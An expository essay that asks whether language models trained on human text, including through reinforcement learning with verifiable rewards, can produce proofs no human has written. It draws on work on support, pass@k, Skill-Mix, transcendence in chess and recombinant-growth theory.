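# Whether recombining human-derived reasoning steps yields solutions no human has written

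## What the question asks

A large language model is a computer program trained to predict how a text continues, using an enormous amount of text written almost entirely by humans. Developers then train it further. For mathematics and programming, they do much of this by rewarding the model whenever an automatic check finds its answer correct. Researchers disagree about what the reward adds. Some have found that it mostly makes the model more likely to give good answers it could already produce, which could suggest that such a model can't surpass the people whose text it learned from. Whether that follows depends on what a model can achieve through recombination, which means putting steps from human work into a sequence or setting where no human has put them.

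The Erdős–Sós conjecture is a good test case. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some pairs of them, and a tree is a connected graph without closed loops. According to the conjecture, which dates from 1964, if a graph has n vertices and its number of edges exceeds (k−1)n/2, then we can find every possible k-edge tree somewhere inside it. Mathematicians had proved approximate versions, and the exact statement for large trees in which no vertex has more than a fixed number of edges. In September 2026, Santos, Stein and Williams were proofreading *Are trees really just butterflies in disguise?* (2026), their partial result on a version with arrows on the edges, when news came that GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, had proved the original conjecture in full. They added a section of about a page that carries the new proof over to their setting.

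Without the arrows, we put the n vertices in a row, in any order, and mark position j whenever an edge joins the first vertex to the vertex at position j. Each edge produces 2(n−1)! marks over all the orders, so the total is 2(n−1)! times the number of edges. We then count only the marks for which the stretch of the row up to position j contains the tree, with the tree's root on the first vertex. The claim is that the two counts differ by at most (k−1)·n!. If the tree appears nowhere in the graph, the second count is zero, and dividing by 2(n−1)! shows that the graph has at most (k−1)n/2 edges, which is the conjecture. The proof of the claim is by induction on the size of the tree. If the root is a leaf, we cut it off and reverse the front part of the row; otherwise we split the tree in two at the root and move a block of the row. Either way, each order loses at most one mark.

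A first course on combinatorics covers counting one set in two ways, induction on trees and one-to-one matching of permutations. In sixty-two years, nobody seems to have combined them like this. Because the human record contained the steps but not the proof, we need to be careful about what kind of limit we say the record sets.

### How a model gives a text a probability

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) describes training on text as adjusting the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write, the model draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats.

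The probability of a whole answer is then a product, which *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019) derives from the chain rule of probability. For a prompt x (say, the statement of a problem) and an answer y of T tokens,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. A 2,000-token answer with a probability of 0.99 at every token has a total probability of about two in a billion. At 0.5 per token, the total is about 10⁻⁶⁰².

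A base model has been trained only to predict text. When researchers call a model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, they are treating it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token. Further training changes this rule.

The further training in question is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model samples answers to a problem, a verifier returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, and an algorithm adjusts the model to raise the average reward. Many variants also penalise the model for drifting away from the base model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual verifiers, which compare the final answer with the known one in mathematics and run a set of tests on the program in coding. Because the model doesn't have to be shown worked solutions,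 many people expected RLVR to produce new methods, much as programs trained by reward had found new strategies in Go. But the model itself produces all the answers that earn a reward, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce unless at least one sample is correct.

Researchers estimate which problems a model can solve using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k. When p = 0.001, a single attempt will almost always fail, but a thousand attempts will include a correct answer about 63% of the time. Pass@k therefore measures a model's reliability when k is small and gives some idea of the limit of what it can solve when k is large. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@256 as a proxy for that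 limit.

Yue and colleagues point out two of the measure's weaknesses. In mathematics, a bad argument can reach the right answer, so they read part of the sampled reasoning by hand. They also concede that with an astronomically large k, even drawing tokens at random from the dictionary would produce a correct solution.

### Support, and why it excludes almost nothing

The support of a policy is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. If human data set a hard limit on what a model can produce, one would expect to find that limit in the support. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues for such a limit with a theorem that RLVR can never reach an answer whose probability under the base model is exactly zero. Such an answer never comes up in a sample, so it never earns a reward, and so no update favours it.

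But a base model has no such answers. Raising e to any power gives a positive number, so the softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability at every point. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every finite text within the model's length limit has a positive probability and is in the support. That was true of the counting proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture before anyone had seen it, and it is true of correct proofs of theorems nobody has yet stated, false proofs, and gibberish. An untrained network with random settings has the same support as the best model. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the point about the softmax and don't base their argument on probabilities of exactly zero.

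The sampling procedure does give some outputs a probability of exactly zero. Yue and colleagues, for instance, sampled with a "top-p" value of 0.95, which keeps just enough of the most likely tokens to make up 95% of the probability at each point and discards the rest. They also cut answers off at 16,384 tokens. But an experimenter can easily change both settings, so neither is a limit imposed by human data.

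### Effective support

What does have content is how improbable an answer is. The effective support of a policy is the set of outputs whose probability exceeds a stated threshold, so that a realistic number of samples would find them. (Readers who go to Wu and colleagues should know that they call this "empirical support", count only correct answers in it, and use "effective support" for correct answers with any probability above zero.)

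They also derive an upper limit on the probability p of an answer that hasn't appeared in k independent samples. The chance of missing such an answer is (1−p)^k. This chance falls below 5% when p exceeds roughly 3/k, so one can be 95% confident that p is below that limit. With 8,192 samples, the most they use for mathematics, the limit is about 3.66 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 2,700.

So the threshold depends on the number of samples. With a million samples, it falls to about three in a million, and the same model has a larger effective support. A claim that a proof is beyond a model means little unless it specifies the number of samples.

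The answer also depends on what counts as one output. A particular text of 2,000 tokens will hardly ever clear a threshold of one in 2,700. If each token has a probability of 0.99, the text misses the threshold by a factor of more than a hundred thousand. But a proof can be worded in an immense number of ways, and their probabilities add up. A proof is within a model's reach if the combined probability of all its wordings clears the threshold. Pass@k measures the total for all the answers that the verifier accepts, whatever their wording or argument.

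### What "no human has written" can mean

An unwritten solution here means a correct proof or program that, as far as anyone can establish, appears in no human record, published or not. This definition leaves open what is new about the solution, and people who argue over whether models produce anything new often mean different things by "new".

Sometimes only a solution's wording is new. Models produce new wording constantly, so we can conclude little from that. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, produced proofs for several problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that one of these, #397, was a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

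A different case is a new combination of known techniques, such as the proof of Erdős Problem #728 from the same month. The problem is to determine how large a+b−n can be when a!·b! divides n!·(a+b−n)!. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) translates it into ordinary mathematics, and the ingredients are easy to recognise. Kummer's theorem converts the question about divisibility into one about how often you carry a digit when adding a number to itself. The Chernoff bound, a standard estimate, shows that few numbers produce too few carries. These numbers don't fill the interval, so a suitable one must exist. Sothanaphan describes similar strategies that Erdős and Carl Pomerance had used on related problems, and *Notes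 on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* classes the problem as open but minor. Still, the literature people found contained related arguments but no earlier solution. OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture is a much more significant case of the same kind, if Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* is right that the tools were old and only their use in that field was new.

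There are also new techniques and concepts, which let people work on problems they couldn't approach before. W. T. Gowers, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), gives the example of Larry Guth and Nets Katz, who solved a related distance problem by bringing unexpected tools into combinatorial geometry, which led to the solution of many other problems. Gowers would have been disturbed if an AI had produced a major new idea like that, and was somewhat relieved that it had found a counterexample instead.

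I wouldn't want to lean too hard on the border between a combination and a technique.

Guth and Katz used existing algebraic geometry. Physics World describes a model that solved another sixty-year-old Erdős problem in under a page by dropping the probabilistic framing everyone had started from, and that solution could fit under either heading. The Erdős–Sós proof looks like a plain combination, but within days Santos and colleagues had adapted it to settle the version with arrows, which also settled a special case of a 1980 conjecture by Stefan Burr. If others keep reusing the trick with the marked rows, mathematicians may come to call it a technique.

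### Three views, and what hangs on them

One view is that using only human reasoning steps barely limits a model, because small enough steps can be recombined into nearly every proof and program. A second view is that a model could write anything in principle, but in practice finds only what its base model already made likely enough to sample. A third view is that the limit is conceptual, because a model may combine human techniques very well and still lack the new ideas that some problems require.

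How to interpret the research on RLVR depends on which of these readings of the bound is right. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR mostly sharpens, meaning that it moves probability towards good outputs that the base model already had within reach. This would show that the model cannot surpass its human sources only if some human had already written everything the base model has within reach. Their experiments compare a trained model with its base model, and no comparison between two models can establish that premise. If the bound is almost empty, the premise is false. If the bound lies in probability, the premise depends on how much probability base models give to unwritten solutions, which has to be measured. If the bound lies in concepts, the premise fails for new combinations but may well hold for new techniques.

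## The view that recombination leaves almost no bound

The case that human steps hardly limit a model starts with counting combinations. There are 79,208,745 ways to pick five skills from a list of 101 skills of writing and argument, such as using a metaphor or reasoning by modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q). If the five must appear together in a short text on one of 100 topics, there are about 7.9 billion possible assignments.

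Proofs give much bigger numbers, because the order of the techniques matters and a proof can use the same one twice. With 1,000 techniques, there are 1,000⁸, or 10²⁴, chains of eight. For comparison, *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) estimates that RedPajama, an open collection of training text, has at most 50 billion sentences. Even if each sentence contained a different chain of eight, the collection would cover only one chain in 20 trillion. If the steps are basic rules of logic, their combinations include every theorem provable from the axioms.

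The first of these counts, 7.9 billion five-skill assignments, is less than 50 billion, though, so a corpus of that size has room for every assignment several times over. At that scale, an argument for novelty has to show that the combinations are rare in human text as well as numerous.

### Arora and Goyal's theory

Arora and Goyal (2023) brought the argument to the study of language models in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. They were responding to the "stochastic parrots" view that everything a model does was already somewhere in its training text.

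They assume that text comes in pieces, from a paragraph to a few pages long, and that understanding a piece takes a certain number of skills drawn at random from a large set. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on multiple-choice questions about the pieces that involve that skill. Its competence at a combination of skills is its success rate on questions about the pieces that involve all of them.

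Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of the pieces. We don't know which 10%, and in principle the mistakes could be concentrated on particular skills. But because each piece has a random set of skills, no group of pieces that small can contain a disproportionate share of the pieces for many skills, so the model has to be fairly good at most of them. To extend this to pairs of skills, Arora and Goyal join the pieces two at a time and treat each pair of skills as one compound skill. A double piece is up to twice as likely to contain a mistake, so a model that halves its error rate has at least the same guarantee for pairs as it previously had for single skills.

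Scaling laws are empirical formulas for how prediction improves as a model and its training data grow. According to the one Arora and Goyal use, making both ten times larger roughly halves the error that remains after subtracting the unpredictability of language itself. Making both ten times larger again then gives combinations of four.

With 10,000 skills there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ combinations of four. A corpus of a trillion tokens contains only a few billion passages of a few hundred tokens each. Even if each passage showed a thousand combinations, the corpus would contain less than 1% of the total. A model trained on it that is competent at a tenth of all combinations must therefore handle many that were not in its training data.

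This is a good answer to the claim that models only repeat, but a weaker one to the question about unwritten proofs. The theory relies heavily on the random draw, and competence here means answering questions about the kind of text the model trained on. Arora and Goyal point out that their measure doesn't cover texts from a different distribution. Proving an open conjecture requires producing one particular combination rather than understanding it, and that combination may look quite unlike a random draw from human writing.

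### What Skill-Mix found

Skill-Mix, which Arora and Goyal helped to design, does test production. The examiner picks k skills and a topic at random, gives the model a definition and an example of each skill, and asks for a text of at most k − 1 sentences that uses them all. In one example, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had to write about dueling using self-serving bias, a metaphor, a statistical syllogism and common-knowledge physics. Its duelist compares the certainty of victory to an object falling to the ground, and would blame any defeat on the uneven field. GPT-4 first wrote one sentence too many, but fixed this when asked to check. When Yu and colleagues tried the four-skill version themselves, they took more than seven minutes per question.

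GPT-4 also graded the assignments, and the researchers spot-checked its grades. These are the shares of assignments that got full marks, counting the best of three attempts. The harsher version leaves out the 17 most common skills and gives no credit for a skill the text names.

| Skills combined | GPT-4 | GPT-4, harsher version | LLaMA-2-70B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 95% | 28% |
| 3 | 68% | 66% | 2% |
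| 4 | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| 5 | 36% | 12% | not tested |
| 6 | 29% | 8% | not tested |

Did GPT-4's texts contain combinations that nobody had written? Yu and colleagues compare two quantities. Let N be the number of skills, T the number of topics, and L the number of sentences in the corpus, and let p_s and p_t be the average frequencies of a skill and a topic. If skills turn up independently of each other, the corpus has at most

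p_s^k · p_t · C(N,k) · T · L

texts that show k of the skills on one of the topics, where C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k skills. If the model gets full marks on a fraction α_k of the assignments, it can write at least α_k · C(N,k) · T such texts. Dividing the first number by the second gives the largest share of the model's successes that the corpus could already have contained:

p_s^k · p_t · L / α_k.

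The number of combinations has cancelled out. The combinations are new because each skill is rare, and multiplying several small frequencies gives a tiny one.

For the harsher version, Yu and colleagues estimate that p_s is at most 0.0144 and p_t is at most 0.0022. This makes the numerator about 0.07 for five skills and 0.001 for six. Dividing by GPT-4's scores of 12% and 8% implies that at least 40% of its five-skill successes and nearly 99% of its six-skill successes were new combinations.

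I trust the conclusion more than the percentages. Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs of skills, and a textbook on rhetoric will use many of these skills close together. The six-skill result has a margin of a factor of 80, but that margin would disappear if each skill after the first were 2.4 times as likely to appear where the others already had. The sample is also small. They tested 100 assignments at each level, and excluding the most common skills should leave about 40 of the five-skill assignments, so a score of 12% means around five texts. RedPajama is also only a stand-in for whatever GPT-4 trained on.

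Later experiments control the training, so researchers don't have to estimate what a model has seen. In *Skill Neologisms* (2026), researchers taught a small model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, two skills that it was bad at. Each skill had its own new token and 300 examples written by GPT-5. The examples combined the skill with up to two others, but never with the second target skill. Given both tokens, the model usually used both skills in one text.

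*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), which also attaches skills to added tokens, reports much less encouraging results. It compares a model's accuracy on combined skills with the product of its accuracies on the separate skills, so a model that gets each of two skills right 90% of the time should get both right 81% of the time. On tasks with digits, when a second trained skill followed the first, the first one's effect was visible in under 20% of outputs for most of the pairings. So a model that can use each of two skills alone can't necessarily use them together. One plausible reason for the difference between the papers is that the examples in *Skill Neologisms* already showed each skill alongside others.

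### Human invention as recombination

People who hold this view can also argue that recombination is how humans invent things. If recombination was enough to produce the human record, it's odd to say that it confines models to that record.

The best-known thinker cited for this view is the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, but his account supports both sides. In *L’Invention Mathématique* he denies that creation consists of making new combinations of known mathematical entities, since anyone could do that and most of the results would be of no interest. He says that to create is to make the few useful ones: "Invention is discernment, choice." He then worries that "choice" suggests a customer looking through samples one after another, when there would be far too many to look through. In the passage that Brain Pickings' *French Polymath Henri Poincaré on How the Inventor’s Mind Works, 1908*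 (2012) reprints, he adds that the sterile combinations never even enter the inventor's mind. So Poincaré agrees that the raw material is old, but he thinks all the difficulty lies in choosing among the combinations. He also thought that no mechanical procedure could replace the mathematician's initiative.

Economists have made a similar argument about technology. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) models new ideas as combinations of old ones, which can then be combined in turn, much as a plant-breeding station crosses existing varieties to get better ones. Say there are 100 ideas and one pair in a hundred yields something useful. The 4,950 pairs give about 50 new ideas. The resulting 150 ideas form 6,225 untried pairs, which give another 62, and the next round gives about 112. Weitzman's main theme is that growth is limited less by generating new ideas than by processing so many of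 them into usable form.

In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) builds on this by treating each combination as a draw from a probability distribution in which very good ideas are extremely rare. If the distribution is exponential, the value of the best of M draws grows only like the logarithm of M. With n ingredients there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, and the logarithm of 2ⁿ is proportional to n, so the best available idea improves steadily as ingredients accumulate, which is enough for economic growth. But multiplying the number of combinations by a million adds only a fixed amount to the quality of the best one, and someone still has to identify it.

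Don Swanson, an information scientist, showed in the 1980s that published work can contain a useful conclusion that nobody has drawn. His example was Raynaud's disease, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes go into spasm in the cold. The method went roughly like this:

1. Collect the articles on what one thing does. Swanson had 25 on changes in the blood that follow from eating fish oil.
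2. Collect the articles on what might help with another. He had 34 on how similar changes in the blood could relieve Raynaud's disease.
3. Check whether the two groups know about each other. The articles had no citations or other bibliographic clues linking them.
4. Join them at the shared middle term. If fish oil changes the blood in a certain way, and such changes help Raynaud patients, then fish oil might help Raynaud patients.
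5. Look for anyone who has already said so. Swanson found no one, and published the medical argument in 1986.

Someone then had to test the hypothesis. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a double-blind trial that randomly assigned 32 patients to fish oil or an olive oil placebo. As support for his method, Swanson quoted an earlier report of a trial in 32 patients, which concluded that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure".

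Every premise was in print, so this is a very clear example of recombination, though the chain is very short, with a single join. Joining the literatures produced a hypothesis that still needed a clinical trial, because two plausible links don't prove a medical claim. In mathematics, valid links do add up to a proof, and a computer can check whether each link is valid. Swanson's method therefore looks more promising for proofs than it was for medicine.

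### Learning from many teachers

A model may also be able to outperform its human sources because it learns from many of them at once. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) define the term as a model scoring higher than the best of the experts who produced its training data. They tested for it in chess.

The researchers took about a billion human chess games from the website Lichess and trained small models to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without giving them the board or the rules. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three levels.

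The result depended on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the model uses its learned probabilities unchanged. Lowering the temperature makes likely tokens even likelier, and near zero the model nearly always picks the most likely one. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. The model with the cap of 1500 didn't outperform the players it learned from.

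Lowering the temperature can help a model beat the players it imitates because their mistakes cancel out. Suppose that in some position 40 out of 100 players make the best move, while the other 60 spread themselves evenly over six bad ones. At temperature 1, a perfect imitator plays the best move 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if each expert is equally likely to have supplied the answer in any position, imitation at temperature 1 can never beat the best expert, since an average can't exceed its largest member. But at a low temperature the model always plays the move with 40 votes, because each bad move has only ten. It beats the best expert only if the most popular moves score better overall than that expert's moves, which fails if everyone makes the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues think this happened to the third model, because the stronger players' moves were less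 varied.

The gain came mostly from a few positions. For the model with the cap of 1000, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, and by more than five in some positions. A weak player might play reasonably until making one terrible blunder, which voting removes.

That goes beyond the human data in playing strength. But Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond what a human expert could devise. The good moves were already in the data as the most common choice.

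In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish this kind of voting from two other ways a model can outperform the experts it learned from. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places, and had simulated experts write paragraphs about it. Because the facts were invented, they couldn't have appeared in the models' earlier training data.

In the voting experiment, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made random errors on the rest. A model that learned from 100 of these experts got over 80% right. The paper calls this skill denoising.

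In the next experiment, the experts had specialities, and each knew 1% or 10% of the network. With enough experts who wrote mostly about what they knew, the model could become almost perfectly accurate. This effect, called skill selection, requires the people who are right about a subject to write about it more than others do, as a lawyer is more likely than a cryptographer to write about law. The model can then rely on different experts for different questions, but it still learns only what at least one of them knew.

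Skill generalization is the form that matters for unwritten solutions. As in Swanson's fish oil case, one expert knows that A is linked to B, a second knows that B is linked to C, and nobody knows how A relates to C. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on 6 million paragraphs of single facts, plus 80,000 two-step facts that each fell within one expert's knowledge, to show it how facts are joined. On two-step questions that crossed between experts, the model got 34% right, against 20% for a baseline using simple statistical shortcuts. Rewording the single facts in several ways raised this to 37%. Letting the model write out its reasoning raised it to over 60%.

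That last improvement gives the view some support. Writing down the middle term B splits a problem nobody could solve into two questions, each of which some expert could answer. Long written reasoning may let a model do this repeatedly. But the model still failed to join the facts in up to 40% of cases, even though it knew nearly all of them individually. Abreu and colleagues also cite earlier work by Ofir Press and others, which found that larger models were no less likely to fail a two-part question when they knew both parts. This fits badly with the steady progress that Arora and Goyal's theory predicts.

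### From existence to discovery

The counts show that far more combinations exist than humans have written down, and the experiments show that models can produce some of the unwritten ones. Neither measures how many of the unwritten combinations correctly solve a problem.

The figure of 10²⁴ chains includes every sequence of eight techniques, whether or not they fit together. Most pairs don't, because the second technique can't be applied to the result of the first. If one technique in 100 can follow any given technique, the seven joins reduce the number of chains to 10¹⁰. If only one in 1,000 can, 1,000 chains remain. Even a valid chain may prove something trivial, and someone trying to prove a particular conjecture needs a chain that ends in that conjecture. We therefore can't conclude much from the original count without knowing what fraction of the chains are usable.

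Skill-Mix also leaves out what Poincaré considered invention, since the examiner chooses the combination and the model only carries it out. *SkillNet* (2026) gives some idea of how much this matters. It studies agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, and it defines a skill as a packaged resource that an agent can load. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did clearly worse when they had to find the skills they needed in a large library than when they were given the right ones, and the drop was larger on hard tasks. Searching a library of packages isn't the same as searching for a proof, but both require choosing what to combine.

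People who hold the view can accept all of this and reply that it applies to human mathematicians too. Mathematicians can't examine all 10²⁴ chains either, but they still find proofs because they have learned from experience what is worth trying. A trained model doesn't pick techniques at random either. If training on human proofs narrows each choice from 1,000 techniques to ten plausible ones, only 10⁸ chains of eight remain, and a computer that can check proofs might get through many of them. On this view, human data helps the model search and does little to limit what it can find.

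I find this reply convincing against the view that a model can only return what people have already written. It is less convincing as a claim that there is almost no bound, because the narrowing it relies on could exclude the answer. With ten candidates at each step, a model discards 99% of the techniques, and it learned what to discard from proofs that people have written. A proof that mathematicians missed for sixty years may need a step that looked implausible to them, and the model is likely to give that step a low probability too.

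## The view that the bound lies in probability

Whether a model can find such a solution in practice depends on how low that probability is. Suppose a proof consists of routine steps that a model always gets right and three moves that it makes with a probability of one in 1,000 each, because mathematicians rarely make them in such a place. On average, one attempt in a billion will contain all three. If each attempt takes 2,000 tokens, the model has to write about two trillion tokens to find the proof once. A company might pay for that to settle a famous conjecture. With six such moves, the chance falls to one in 10¹⁸, and nobody could afford enough attempts.

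People who hold this second view can accept all the claims about the number of possible combinations, but they argue that no realistic number of samples will find the unwritten proof. Training by reward doesn't obviously help, because a verifier that returns only 1 or 0 gives an attempt with two of the three moves the same score as gibberish.

### What the reward does to the probabilities

Fix one problem. Write q(y) for the probability that the base model gives to an answer y, π(y) for the trained model's probability, and R(y) for the reward. When training includes a penalty for leaving the base model, the aim is to find the π that maximises

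J(π) = Σ π(y)·R(y) − β · Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/q(y)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The number β sets the price of moving away. (Wu and colleagues define β the other way up, so their formulas have βR where these have R/β.)

The solution is

π*(y) = q(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of q(y)·exp(R(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for R(y) and substitute the result into J. Everything collapses to

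J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π, π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*.

With a reward of 1 or 0, the formula simplifies. Let s be the base model's total probability of a correct answer. Optimal training multiplies the base model's odds of success, s/(1−s), by exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β = 0.1. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the trained model solves it 96% of the time. Odds of one in a billion improve to about one in 45,000.

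An answer with zero probability under the base model also has zero probability at the optimum, since multiplying zero by anything gives zero. Two correct answers keep exactly the same ratio of probabilities, so if the base model was a thousand times as likely to write the textbook proof as the strange one, the optimum is too. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the base model with all the wrong answers removed and the probabilities of the correct ones scaled up.

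Tiny probabilities can still become large. Yue and colleagues set β to 0.001 in one experiment, and exp(1000) is about 10⁴³⁴. Taken literally, this means the optimum would almost always solve a problem that the base model solves once in 10⁴⁰⁰ attempts. Practical algorithms rescale the rewards, so the number isn't realistic, but the optimum clearly isn't what prevents models from finding improbable proofs.

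No training run can compute the optimum, because that would mean scoring every possible text, so the run has to rely on samples. In the experiments where Yue and colleagues did the training themselves, the model usually wrote eight answers each time a problem came up. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, the problem has to come up about 125,000 times before we should expect a single correct answer for training to reinforce.

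In one version of their paper, Wu and colleagues offer a proof of roughly the claim that an answer never becomes likelier if it is never sampled. They consider a correct text that is never sampled while training pushes down the wrong answers that are. By their limit, the probability of a text of T tokens can grow by a factor of at most exp(2ηTK) after K updates with step size η. They argue that a finite multiple of a negligible probability is still negligible. But with 2,000 tokens, 1,000 updates and a step size of 0.001, the factor is exp(4000), or about 10¹⁷³⁷, so the limit rules out almost nothing.

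The proof also assumes that training can adjust the score for each text separately. A real network computes all its scores from the same weights, so training on one problem can change what it does on another. If a model learns from easier problems that an unusual move is worth trying, that move may become more likely in a proof the model has never sampled. The derivation does not show how large this effect is.

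Wu and colleagues have moved from theorems towards measurement. Their paper was originally titled *The Invisible Leash: Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin*, and the first finding in its abstract was a theoretical argument about solutions whose initial probability is zero. By January 2026 the subtitle was *Why RLVR May or May Not Escape Its Origin*, and the abstract described an empirical investigation of what happens "under current training conditions". The latest version has a question mark after "Leash", and its main result is a count of solved questions. By contrast, *On the Limits of RLVR*, a conference abstract with a very similar argument, claims to prove that RLVR "predominantly preserves" the base model's support. A theorem about support would have no exceptions, so "predominantly" describes a measurement.

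### Where base models overtake trained ones

The best-known measurements come from Yue and colleagues. For mathematics, they compared each base model with a version of it that another group had trained by RLVR. The base models were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The six sets of test problems ranged from school word problems to AIME 2024, a difficult American competition. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples.

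With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at k = 128. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models chosen for their strong AIME results, were also overtaken, although training had given an initial lead of nearly 30% in that comparison. Yue and colleagues found similar results in programming and in geometry problems with pictures, though the starting models there had usually already had some training on instructions.

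A model can become better on average while solving fewer problems. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model had more Minerva problems that it solved nearly every time, fewer that it solved 10% or 20% of the time, and more that it never solved. Its average rose because the increase in problems it nearly always solved outweighed the increase in problems it never solved.

The formula for the optimum multiplies the odds of success by a factor greater than 1, so no problem should become harder. These losses must therefore come from the way training approximates the optimum, with few samples and one set of weights for every problem. A better training method might avoid them with the same data, which weakens the claim that the data imposes the bound.

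Yue and colleagues tried several changes to the method, and none was enough:

- They compared six training algorithms. With each, the trained model's score on one attempt stayed more than 40 points below the base model's score on 256.
- They raised the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32. Pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook.
- They added the KL penalty, with β = 0.001. The score on one attempt hardly changed, while pass@128 fell a lot, which is odd for a penalty meant to keep the model near its base.
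- They raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped a little too, so lost variety explains only part of the gap.

They also tested whether the trained model's reasoning was already typical of the base model, using perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A perplexity of 1 would mean the model gave every token a probability of 1. On two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model, the base model's perplexity was as low on the trained model's answers as on the most typical of its own.

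Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning paths were already in the base model. But perplexity is an average per token, so it doesn't reflect a text's length. At a perplexity of 1.2, a particular answer of 2,000 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵⁸. The perplexity test shows that training didn't produce a strange new style of reasoning, but the pass@k curves are much better evidence about which problems the base model can solve.

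### Questions kept, gained and lost

A model's total score stays the same if training lets it solve ten new problems but makes it fail ten it used to solve. Wu and colleagues therefore compared the starting model and the trained model on each question. They sampled both equally often and checked whether each produced at least one accepted answer. For mathematics they mostly drew 4,096 or 8,192 samples per question, and for most other subjects 1,024 or 2,048.

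These are the results. The last two rows cover only mathematics, and OLMo got only 256 samples per question.

| Trained model | Both solve | Only trained model solves | Only starting model solves | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
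| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
| Open Vision Reasoner 7B | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row, but some rows are stronger evidence than others. ProRL has about four losses for every gain, which is hard to attribute to chance. Phi-4 has 23 losses and 16 gains. That difference of seven questions is weak evidence, because sampling the same model twice would also produce some apparent gains and losses on questions it rarely solves.

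Training mainly made all these models more reliable. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, where neighbouring points must get different colours, ProRL was right 96% of the time on one attempt and its starting model 12%. With 2,048 attempts, both solved every question. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL was right 28% of the time on one attempt and the starting model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts the starting model had solved 40% of the questions and ProRL 30%.

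On three kinds of puzzle, however, including another version of graph colouring, ProRL stayed ahead of the starting model up to the largest number of samples. Wu and colleagues suggest that the starting model could already do the separate operations but rarely got them all right in one answer, and that the reward made the combination more reliable. They also suggest that ProRL had learned to write answers in the format the checker accepts. They cleaned up the formatting before scoring, which should have removed at least some of this effect.

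Losses can also grow during training. Wu and colleagues followed a model with 1.5 billion parameters through 300 steps of training with the DAPO algorithm. Its pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88% to under 80%. On two other sets, the model briefly solved more questions than at the start, but finished by solving fewer.

The table counts questions, which seriously limits what it can show about unwritten solutions. If the trained model solves an old question with an argument nobody has seen before, the question still goes in the column for both models. Human authors also already knew the answers to these test questions. The experiments therefore show how training changes which hard problems with known answers a model can solve, and we have to infer what happens on open problems.

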